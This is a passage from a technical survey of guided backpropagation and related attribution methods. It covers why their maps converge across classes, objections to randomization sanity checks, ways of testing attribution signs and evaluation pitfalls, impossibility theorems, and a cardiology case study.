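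To measure convergence, they started the backward pass from two random vectors and computed the cosine of the angle between the results at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They did this for 200 images with VGG-16 and with ResNet-50, which has connections that skip layers. All the modified methods reached at least 0.99 except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input. When they explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, the converging methods gave nearly the same map, with an SSIM close to 1 between the two. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

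DeepLIFT avoids convergence by mixing positive and negative relevance. When Sixt and colleagues kept the two separate, DeepLIFT converged too. Adding a little negative relevance does not prevent convergence, since the αβ rule still converged at its common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. At α = 5 and β = 4, the rule converged less strongly on VGG-16 but gave noisier maps.

Mixing rules helped only partly. With the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, VGG-16's maps changed under randomization, but mainly by becoming stronger or weaker in whole regions, while the details stayed the same. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the mixture did not prevent convergence across the image.

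### Why guided backpropagation fails differently

The theorem about non-negative matrices does not cover GBP, because GBP clips the signals and leaves the negative weights in the matrices, so its backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues refer to the image-recovery analysis for this case.

Clipping does also draw different signals together, however. Take two unrelated random signals in a wide layer, with a cosine of 0 between them. After clipping, neither has any negative entries, and their cosine is 1/π, or about 0.32. A random weight matrix roughly preserves the angle, and the next clipping step reduces it again. In general, clipping changes a cosine of ρ to

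(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ·(π − arccos ρ)) / π.

Over five layers, the cosine between the two signals rises from 0 to 0.32, 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74. With the ordinary gradient, it would stay near 0. The forward mask doesn't change this, because it removes the same units from both signals.

This calculation assumes random weights and explains only part of the effect. Even if the signals for two classes were quite different at the first hidden layer, they would all be non-negative, and averaging over many active filters would still give something close to the image for both classes. A single hidden layer with many filters is enough for GBP to lose the class information, whereas the z+ rule loses it gradually as relevance passes through the layers.

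### Objections to the randomization tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) covered parts of an image with a blurred copy, in the order given by each method's map, and recorded how the prediction changed. GBP and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, whereas the randomization test ranks these two groups in the opposite order.

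One of their explanations is that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, the factor is 1 for identical maps and 0.005 for unrelated ones. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise in some respects, so their good results may partly reflect this.

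The choice of measure also matters for Grad-CAM. By SSIM, its maps for Inception V3 stayed about as similar to the originals as GBP's did, although Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the whole test that Grad-CAM passes.

Binder and colleagues also object that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the score cannot depend on it, whether the upper layers' weights are learned or random. A correct explanation must give that pixel zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps similar. When everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 was randomized, the LRP maps still showed a lake surface and an area of grass as irrelevant. Units with large activations also tend to keep a strong influence on the output when the weights above them change. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the class scores before and after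 randomizing one layer were clearly correlated, so the function had not changed completely.

These objections undermine the test as a way of ranking methods, because a low similarity may be due to noise and a moderately high one may be legitimate. They are less effective as a defense of GBP. Its maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes have a correlation of 0.99, and the intact lower layers cannot justify this because the comparison involves no randomization. Both maps describe the same trained network, and the two class scores depend very differently on the same pixels. Noise may explain why the gradient's correlation is only 0.44 in this comparison, but it gives no reason to expect a good method to reach 0.99.

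Binder and colleagues summarise further criticism. The original study often discarded the signs of the scores, and integrated gradients passes the cascading test when they are kept. Other researchers found that the same method can pass or fail depending on the task and the model. For example, if a task has only one informative region, a network may have to use it whatever its other weights are. Zheng and colleagues list proposed repairs, including processing the maps differently before comparing them and averaging over several samples to reduce noise.

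### Reading the maps as information

Zheng, Sang and Xu offer a single explanation for GBP, RectGrad and the z+ rule. All three delete terms from the backward pass in a way that increases the match between the backward signal and the layer's activations, measured by their dot product. Deleting negative terms increases the dot product because activations after a ReLU are never negative.

Their first theorem generalises the image-recovery result. In a random network with one wide hidden layer, any rule of this kind returns approximately the input if the weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Gaussian weights are one example. Their second theorem covers deeper networks. If the signal arriving at a hidden layer already matches that layer's activations, the signal one layer down will match the input at least as well as if the arriving signal had been random, so the match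 can build up from layer to layer. The proof assumes that the weight vectors are equally long and perpendicular to each other, which is nearly true of random vectors in high dimensions.

On VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary backward rule with each of the three modified rules, one layer at a time from the top. The maps became more similar to the input as more layers used the modified rule. The effect was much stronger with random weights than with trained ones. The trained weight vectors were further from perpendicular to one another and varied more in length.

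They also compared three kinds of random weights. Gaussian weights and weights spread evenly around a ring gave similar results. Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours some directions over others, gave a much poorer match and distorted the colours. The earlier theory by Nie and colleagues assumed Gaussian weights but did not claim that other distributions would do worse, so the experiment extends their result more than it contradicts it, although it was presented as evidence against their theory.

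Another experiment removed weights instead of randomizing them. In fully connected layers, Zheng and colleagues kept the connections from only 0.25% of the input units, and in convolutional layers they kept only the first row and column of each filter. The maps then lost much of their content, whereas random weights left it largely intact. This shows that the modified methods can respond to changes in the upper layers, but their maps change little when enough active units remain to rebuild the match. However, removing nearly all the connections is far more drastic than randomizing them. It also produces matrices with many zeros, for which the rank-1 theorem may not hold, so the result does not refute the theorem.

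One experiment tested whether large activations keep the maps stable by running the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest 10% of the nonzero ones. The two maps differed when the pass started from low layers but were almost the same when it started from high layers, so the large activations were not essential.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people should read these maps as the input information a network uses, not as importance scores. On this reading, a negative value is part of the recovered picture, like a dark pixel in a photograph, rather than evidence against the class, and deleting it would damage the picture. They use the maps to follow how information changes through a network. In one photograph of a loupe that the network misclassified as a tub, the colours and background faded in successive layers while a drain-like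 shape became more prominent, which suggested a reason for the mistake.

This reading fits the signs better than the usual one, but "uses" is too strong, because the map shows at most that the information reached active units. In a random network, the map shows the whole image even though the network has learned nothing about which parts matter. The maps also barely differ between classes, so they cannot show whether the drain raised or lowered the score for "tub".

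### Different paths behind similar maps

A map can also stay the same when the paths in the backward pass change. In the network y = −3·ReLU(2 − x) + ReLU(5 − x) at x = 1, the gradient is +2, the sum of +3 from one path and −1 from another. A single direct connection with a weight of +2 would give the same gradient. *Playing the Network Backward* proposes comparing the paths. Its backward game assigns a probability to every path, and the Hellinger distance measures the difference between two such distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no path in common.

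Randomizing the networks from the top down raised this distance sharply at the first randomized layer, and it then stayed near the level for completely random networks. Some of the maps still kept part of their structure. On a vision transformer, αβ-LRP maps from the trained and the fully randomized network had a rank correlation of about 0.45. Across individual images, the distance between paths was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with correlations no stronger than 0.19.

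For the gradient and the αβ rules, the backward calculation depends on the learned weights, but adding up the paths into one number per pixel removes much of that dependence. The experiment did not include GBP, which has the additional problem that clipping deletes some of the paths before they are added.

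## Choosing and testing explanation methods when sign matters

A user can test the sign of an attribution by changing the feature, running the network again and checking whether the network's output score rises or falls. This doesn't require tracing any paths through the network.

### Changing a feature to a meaningful alternative

How to compare the sign of an attribution with the sign of the change in the score depends on what the attribution is meant to describe. If it describes the effect of increasing a feature, as the gradient does, the attribution multiplied by the change in the feature should have the same sign as the change in the score. If it describes a contribution measured from a reference value, setting the feature to that value should lower the score when the attribution is positive and raise it when the attribution is negative.

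In the infection network y = 2e − 3·ReLU(m) − 1, the output for a person who is exposed and immune (e = 1, m = +1) is −2. Changing m to −1 ("at risk") raises the output to +1, which changes the prediction from "healthy" to "infected". GBP gives m a score of zero, so changing this one input reveals that the prediction depends on a feature GBP missed.

The size of the input change can affect the result. The table shows four changes to x in the example network, y = −3·ReLU(2 − x) + ReLU(5 − x), starting from x = 1, where y = 1. The gradient there is +2 and the GBP score is −1.

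| New x | New score | Change in score | Gradient × change in x | GBP × change in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | +8 | −4 |

The score rises and then falls as x goes from 1 to 5, so someone who tried only x = 5 would wrongly conclude that GBP had the right sign and the gradient the wrong one. An attribution that disagrees with the effect of a very small change is wrong about the local effect, but one that disagrees only with the effect of a large change may do so because the network's slope varies. A yes-or-no feature such as immunity has no realistic small change, although the network can still be given a value of 0.9.

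The usual test for images is occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in the output. In a 2024 review of 75 studies, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Munroe, da Silva and colleagues point out that the result depends on the size of the patch and the value that fills it. Altered images also differ from the training data, which alone may change the output. Wang and colleagues likewise note that it is hard to separate the effect of losing an important feature from the noise that removing it introduces.

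Two values that are each ordinary can also be unrealistic together. Sarpong and Commey give the example of two features that are always equal in the data, so changing only one produces an input unlike any the model was trained on. In the infection data, nobody was both sick and immune, so changing a sick person's record to immune would also produce such an input.

Munroe and colleagues describe the Swap Test, which avoids blank patches. To explain why a network classified a brain scan as showing Alzheimer's disease, the experimenter takes a random scan of a healthy person, replaces one patch with the corresponding patch from the patient's scan, and records the change in the output. The experimenter repeats this with several healthy scans and averages the patch's effect. The method suits brain scans better than everyday photographs because the same position in each scan shows roughly the same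 anatomy.

The direction of the swap matters when features interact. Suppose damage to either of two brain regions is enough for the diagnosis, and the patient has both. Copying either region into a healthy scan raises the score for the disease. But replacing either region with healthy tissue in the patient's scan changes nothing, because the other is still damaged. Changing pairs of features as well as single ones would reveal the interaction, but takes many more runs.

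### Explaining the score and its negative

Comparing the explanations for y and −y is a useful check, because GBP often fails to give a feature opposite attributions for the two. The check takes one extra backward pass, and it avoids the problem of unrealistic images because it doesn't alter the input. If a feature's score has the same sign in both explanations, at least one of those signs is wrong.

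Comparing the two explanations does not show which one is wrong. In the other small infection network, which contains ReLU(2 − m), GBP scores immunity correctly when explaining "infected" but omits it when explaining "healthy". Rejecting both because they don't match would discard a correct explanation.

A feature can also pass this check and still have the wrong sign. With one hidden layer this is impossible, because the gradient is the GBP score for y minus the GBP score for −y. If the first is positive and the second negative, the gradient must be positive. Deeper networks offer no such guarantee. Take

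y = ReLU(20 + ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x + 1)) − ReLU(4 − x)

at x = 1, where y = 8. GBP gives x a score of +1 for y and −1 for −y, which are exactly opposite. But the gradient is −3, and raising x to 2 lowers y to 5. Clipping removes the path with the weight of −5 from both explanations, so comparing them cannot reveal that it is missing.

### Planting a feature that lowers the score

A more demanding check is to train a network on data containing a feature with a known inhibiting role. For example, an experimenter could add a small mark to some photographs of dogs and label those "not dog", while unmarked dogs keep the label "dog". After training, adding the mark to new photographs of dogs should lower the dog score. The experimenter should confirm this before looking at any attributions, because an attribution of zero for the mark would be correct if the network had ignored it.

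The expected sign for each pixel depends on the mark's colour. If a mark lowers the score, its pixels should mostly have negative gradients if it is white and positive gradients if it is black. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply each pixel's attribution by its marked value minus its unmarked value, and add the results. For a faint version of the mark, where the gradient predicts the score change well, the total should be negative. A total near zero suggests an omission, and a positive total suggests a sign reversal.

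This test needs more than one trained network, because GBP's omissions can vary between training runs, as the two infection networks show. It is also useful to include a control network for which the mark is unrelated to the label. Clark and colleagues found that several attribution methods highlighted a watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it.

Planted features may also be simpler than natural ones. Zheng and colleagues examined four kinds of backdoor, in which a hidden trigger makes a network output the attacker's chosen class. GBP correctly highlighted the triggers. They then fed the GBP maps back into the network as images. For two kinds of trigger, BadNet and Dynamic, the map alone produced a similar decision. For the other two, InputAware and WaNet, the decision changed considerably, which suggests that these triggers depend on the rest of the image.

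Most backdoor-based tests of attribution methods use BadNet or its variants, so they cover only features that work regardless of context and support the class the network chose. Guided backpropagation can therefore do well on these tests without being able to detect evidence against a class.

### How common evaluations hide sign errors

Many evaluations discard the sign of each score before measuring anything. Taking absolute values hides sign reversals but not omissions, because scores of zero are unchanged. Heatmaps that show only positive scores make a supporting feature with a negative score look irrelevant.

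Insertion and deletion tests do use the order of the signed scores. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) describes the standard versions. Insertion starts from a blank reference image and adds pixels from highest score to lowest. Deletion removes pixels from the original image in the same order. Each test averages the network's output over the steps, and a good ranking should give a high average for insertion and a low one for deletion.

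These averages can miss an omission completely. Suppose three features A, B and C contribute +3, +1 and −2 to a score, and the score is zero when all three are absent. The table compares the insertion results for four sets of attributions.

| Attributions for A, B, C | Order of insertion | Score after each step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 3, 1, −2 | A, B, C | 3, 4, 2 | 3 |
| C omitted: 3, 1, 0 | A, B, C | 3, 4, 2 | 3 |
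| Absolute values: 3, 1, 2 | A, C, B | 3, 1, 2 | 2 |
| A reversed: −3, 1, −2 | B, C, A | 1, −1, 2 | 0.67 |

The test penalises the reversed sign but not the omission, because C comes last either way. Deletion ranks the four the same way. A better test for omitted negative evidence is to remove features starting with the most negative score and check that the output rises. If a method gives C a score of zero, C is tied with every irrelevant feature, so the output will rise less reliably.

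In the table, negative attributions count as evidence against the class, which is doubtful for guided backpropagation. If negative values are part of the recovered picture, as Zheng and colleagues argue, an insertion test that leaves out those pixels removes useful information. They tested this by comparing signed and absolute scores on a ResNet18 image classifier with 92.47% accuracy.

Their measure is

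S = 1 − ‖v·A* − v·A‖₁ / ‖v·A‖₁,

where A is the list of values entering the last layer for the original image, A* is the list for the altered input, and v contains the last layer's weights for the chosen class. ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. S is 1 if the class receives exactly the same evidence from both inputs, and 0 if the difference is as large as the original evidence.

They tried three altered inputs: the image without the pixels with low signed GBP scores, the image without the pixels with small absolute scores, and the GBP map itself, rescaled to the range of an image. For each, they compared the values of S for images that the network had classified correctly and incorrectly. S was only weakly related to whether the prediction was correct with signed scores, more strongly with absolute scores, and most strongly with the map itself.

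This supports the idea that the pixels with negative GBP scores contain information the network can use. It does not show that the signs are wrong, because the experiment measured how well S tracks correct predictions, not whether each pixel raises or lowers the score. The paper presents the results as histograms without correlation coefficients, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The dataset is given as CIFAR-10 in the text but as ImageNet in the caption for this comparison. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage of the map itself to artefacts from masking, but a rescaled GBP map is also an unusual input for a classifier.

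Their theory could also explain why GBP does well in tests that remove high-scoring pixels. Those pixels tend to feed many active units, so removing them disrupts the decision. A method could pass such a test without showing which class the pixels support.

Zhang and McMillan show that a high insertion score can be misleading for another reason. They optimised maps directly for insertion. On ImageNet with a ResNet50 network, these maps averaged 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method in the study. They then disabled the internal channels that had supported the original prediction. The optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score, while the other methods compared kept 38–46%. So the optimised maps produced the right output largely through parts of the network that the original prediction did not depend on.

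In the same study, integrated gradients had the lowest insertion score of any method on both datasets and both main networks, but the best or second-best deletion score. The ranking of methods therefore depends heavily on the test. The study did not include GBP.

### Matching the method to the question

The right method depends on what the user wants to know.

| Question | Suitable method | Main caution |
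|---|---|---|
| What in this image excites a unit? | GBP | It leaves out inhibition, and maps for different units can look alike |
| What would change the output? | The signed gradient for small changes, rerunning the network for larger ones | The gradient misses effects beyond a flat region |
| What made up the score? | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP's ε rule with a small ε | The answer depends on the reference value |
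| What speaks against the prediction? | The negative values from a signed method, followed by a removal test | Methods that keep only positive terms cannot answer this |

With several classes, a feature can count against the prediction either by lowering the predicted class's score or by raising a competing class's score more than the predicted one. In the dog-and-wolf example, the pointed ears support "dog" if one explains the dog score alone, but count against it if one explains the dog score minus the wolf score. The gradient of this difference equals the dog gradient minus the wolf gradient. However, subtracting GBP's map for "wolf" from its map for "dog" generally gives a different result from applying GBP to the difference directly.

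Agreement between explanation methods can be uninformative. For example, GBP and LRP's z+ rule often give similar maps, but both discard negative terms. Methods can also disagree substantially. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend checking first that the methods explain the same output and use the same features, then that they use the same reference, and finally how much of the difference comes from sampling error. A disagreement counts as a real conflict between methods only after these checks.

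### General limits on attribution

Even a method that keeps every sign may not answer a user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method from game theory. Complete means the same as before, except that the reference score can be an average over many inputs. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have under its own function.

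The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attributions and must choose between two hypotheses about the model near an input, for instance that the score rises with a feature or that it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by specificity, the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity, the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is measured in the worst case over all models that fit the true hypothesis. Guessing without the attributions, by rejecting the first hypothesis with probability p, gives a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, the theorem implies that no rule based on complete and linear attributions is guaranteed to do better than such guessing.

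The example network has only one feature, so completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. At x = 3, with a baseline of 0, the attribution is +3, although increasing x lowers the score. At x = 0.5, with a baseline of 5, the attribution is 0, although the score there rises by 2 per unit of x. So a positive attribution does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the feature has no effect.

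Bilodeau and colleagues mention a clinical trial study that used near-zero Shapley values to conclude that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The theorem does not prove that conclusion false, but it means the values alone cannot establish it.

The proof assumes that the model can behave differently near the input than far from it. It does not rule out success for simple models, and most methods give correct answers for linear ones. The gradient remains reliable for very small changes to the input because it does not depend on a distant reference. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to measure the answer. In experiments on eight datasets, including tables and images, they also found that complete and linear methods can fail in practice.

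Sarpong and Commey present the theorem as a limit on every attribution method, but it applies only to complete methods, and GBP is not complete. Being exempt is no advantage, because GBP can get the sign wrong even for the very small changes that the gradient describes correctly.

*Prospector Heads* (2024) responds with a method deliberately built without completeness or linearity, so its scores for the parts of an input do not have to add up to the prediction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggested, because attributions to single features can fail even for a very simple function with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. This would suit the patient with two damaged brain regions that have an effect only together.

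Correlated features cause another problem when several models predict equally well. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ make the same predictions, but one relies only on x₁ and the other only on x₂, so a correct ranking of the features must differ between the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in such cases. It proposes averaging the attributions over many models, which gives the two features equal credit. But the average describes the group of models and could be wrong about the one a hospital or bank uses.

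### When to use guided backpropagation

GBP is still useful for visualization. It needs only one backward pass, and its maps are sharper than gradient maps. They can draw attention to a watermark, a trigger or part of the background that nobody had thought to examine. For example, Zheng and colleagues' maps of a loupe mistaken for a tub suggested that a drain-like shape was responsible. A user could test this hypothesis by editing the shape out of the photograph and checking whether the score for "tub" falls.

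Guided backpropagation (GBP) maps alone do not prove whether a network relies on a feature. A bright region might appear in the map for any class, and a region may be blank because clipping removed a decisive feature. Munroe and colleagues call GBP's independence from a network's higher layers undesirable for an interpretability method.

The second mistake is probably more dangerous in an audit. Suppose a bank wants to show that a loan model does not use applicants' postcodes. A GBP score of zero could mean that the postcode acts through an inhibitory connection. A much better test would be to change the postcode for many applicants and record how the model's output changes, although this would miss effects that pass through correlated features such as income.

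### A recent use in cardiology

Researchers continue to use GBP in medicine. Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, applied it to a network that locates the extra electrical pathway this disorder creates between the upper and lower chambers of the heart. Doctors can destroy the pathway with a catheter if they know where it is. The network uses a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, to predict which of 24 regions contains the pathway. The data were 8,842 ECGs simulated from a model of one healthy person's heart, and the network chosen for explanation was 95.03% accurate on the test set.

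Ragonesi and colleagues compared GBP with Grad-CAM and with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two maps. Grad-CAM highlighted broad stretches of many leads, while GBP picked out specific ones. For each region, they added up the absolute Guided Grad-CAM scores in each lead over all correctly classified test ECGs. They concluded that lead V2 mattered most, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL, and suggested that future networks might need only the most important leads.

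This index cannot show whether a lead's signal counted for or against a location. Grad-CAM sets its negative values to zero, so the sign of the product comes from GBP, and taking absolute values removes it. If GBP gives a point in the signal a score of zero, the product is zero too. The paper uses absolute values because an earlier ECG study found that they matched the features medical experts considered relevant. Yet direction matters in this field, since some of the diagnostic rules it reviews depend on whether the first part of the heartbeat's main wave is positive, negative or flat in a given lead.

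The expert who generated the simulated data checked the maps against the known spread of electrical activity through the heart. The ranking of leads also agreed with an earlier study of the same data, which found that V2 was the most sensitive to the pathway's location. Ragonesi and colleagues took this agreement as support for the view that the network uses real features of electrical conduction, but cautioned that V2's importance might reflect this one person's heart orientation and electrode positions.

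The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because GBP maps partly reproduce their input. V2 could receive high scores because its signal varies strongly, even if the network made little use of it. Neither check changed the signal and measured the network's response. One could replace V2 with the same lead from an ECG for another region, leave the other 11 leads unchanged, and see whether the predicted region changes. Because no heart could produce the resulting ECG, it would be worthwhile to also train a network without V2. This second test would show whether V2 contains information that the other leads lack, but not how much the original network relied on it.

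### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The items cover:

1. the model and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing before display
3. the reference value
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or sampling method
6. which formal requirements the method satisfies
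7. approximation error and random seeds
8. the result of a randomization test
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known failure modes

For GBP, items 3 to 5 mostly do not apply, because it uses no reference, path or samples. Item 1 matters more than usual, because GBP can give unrelated explanations for a score and its negative, and for a score and the corresponding probability. Under item 2, authors should state whether the displayed values are signed, absolute or clipped. Under item 6, they would have to report that GBP violates implementation invariance.

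The ECG study provides much of this information. It identifies the explained output as the score before the softmax, gives the formula for the backward pass, and reports using absolute values and only correctly classified examples.

A GBP study could complete the checklist without mentioning sign errors. In Sarpong and Commey's table linking methods to failure modes, the entry for GBP lists only that it fails randomization tests. It would help if studies also reported what positive and negative values are supposed to mean, which ReLUs the software modified, and how often the signs agreed with the effect of changing the features. A study that shows only absolute values could still report how often the signs agreed, because GBP computes the signed scores first.
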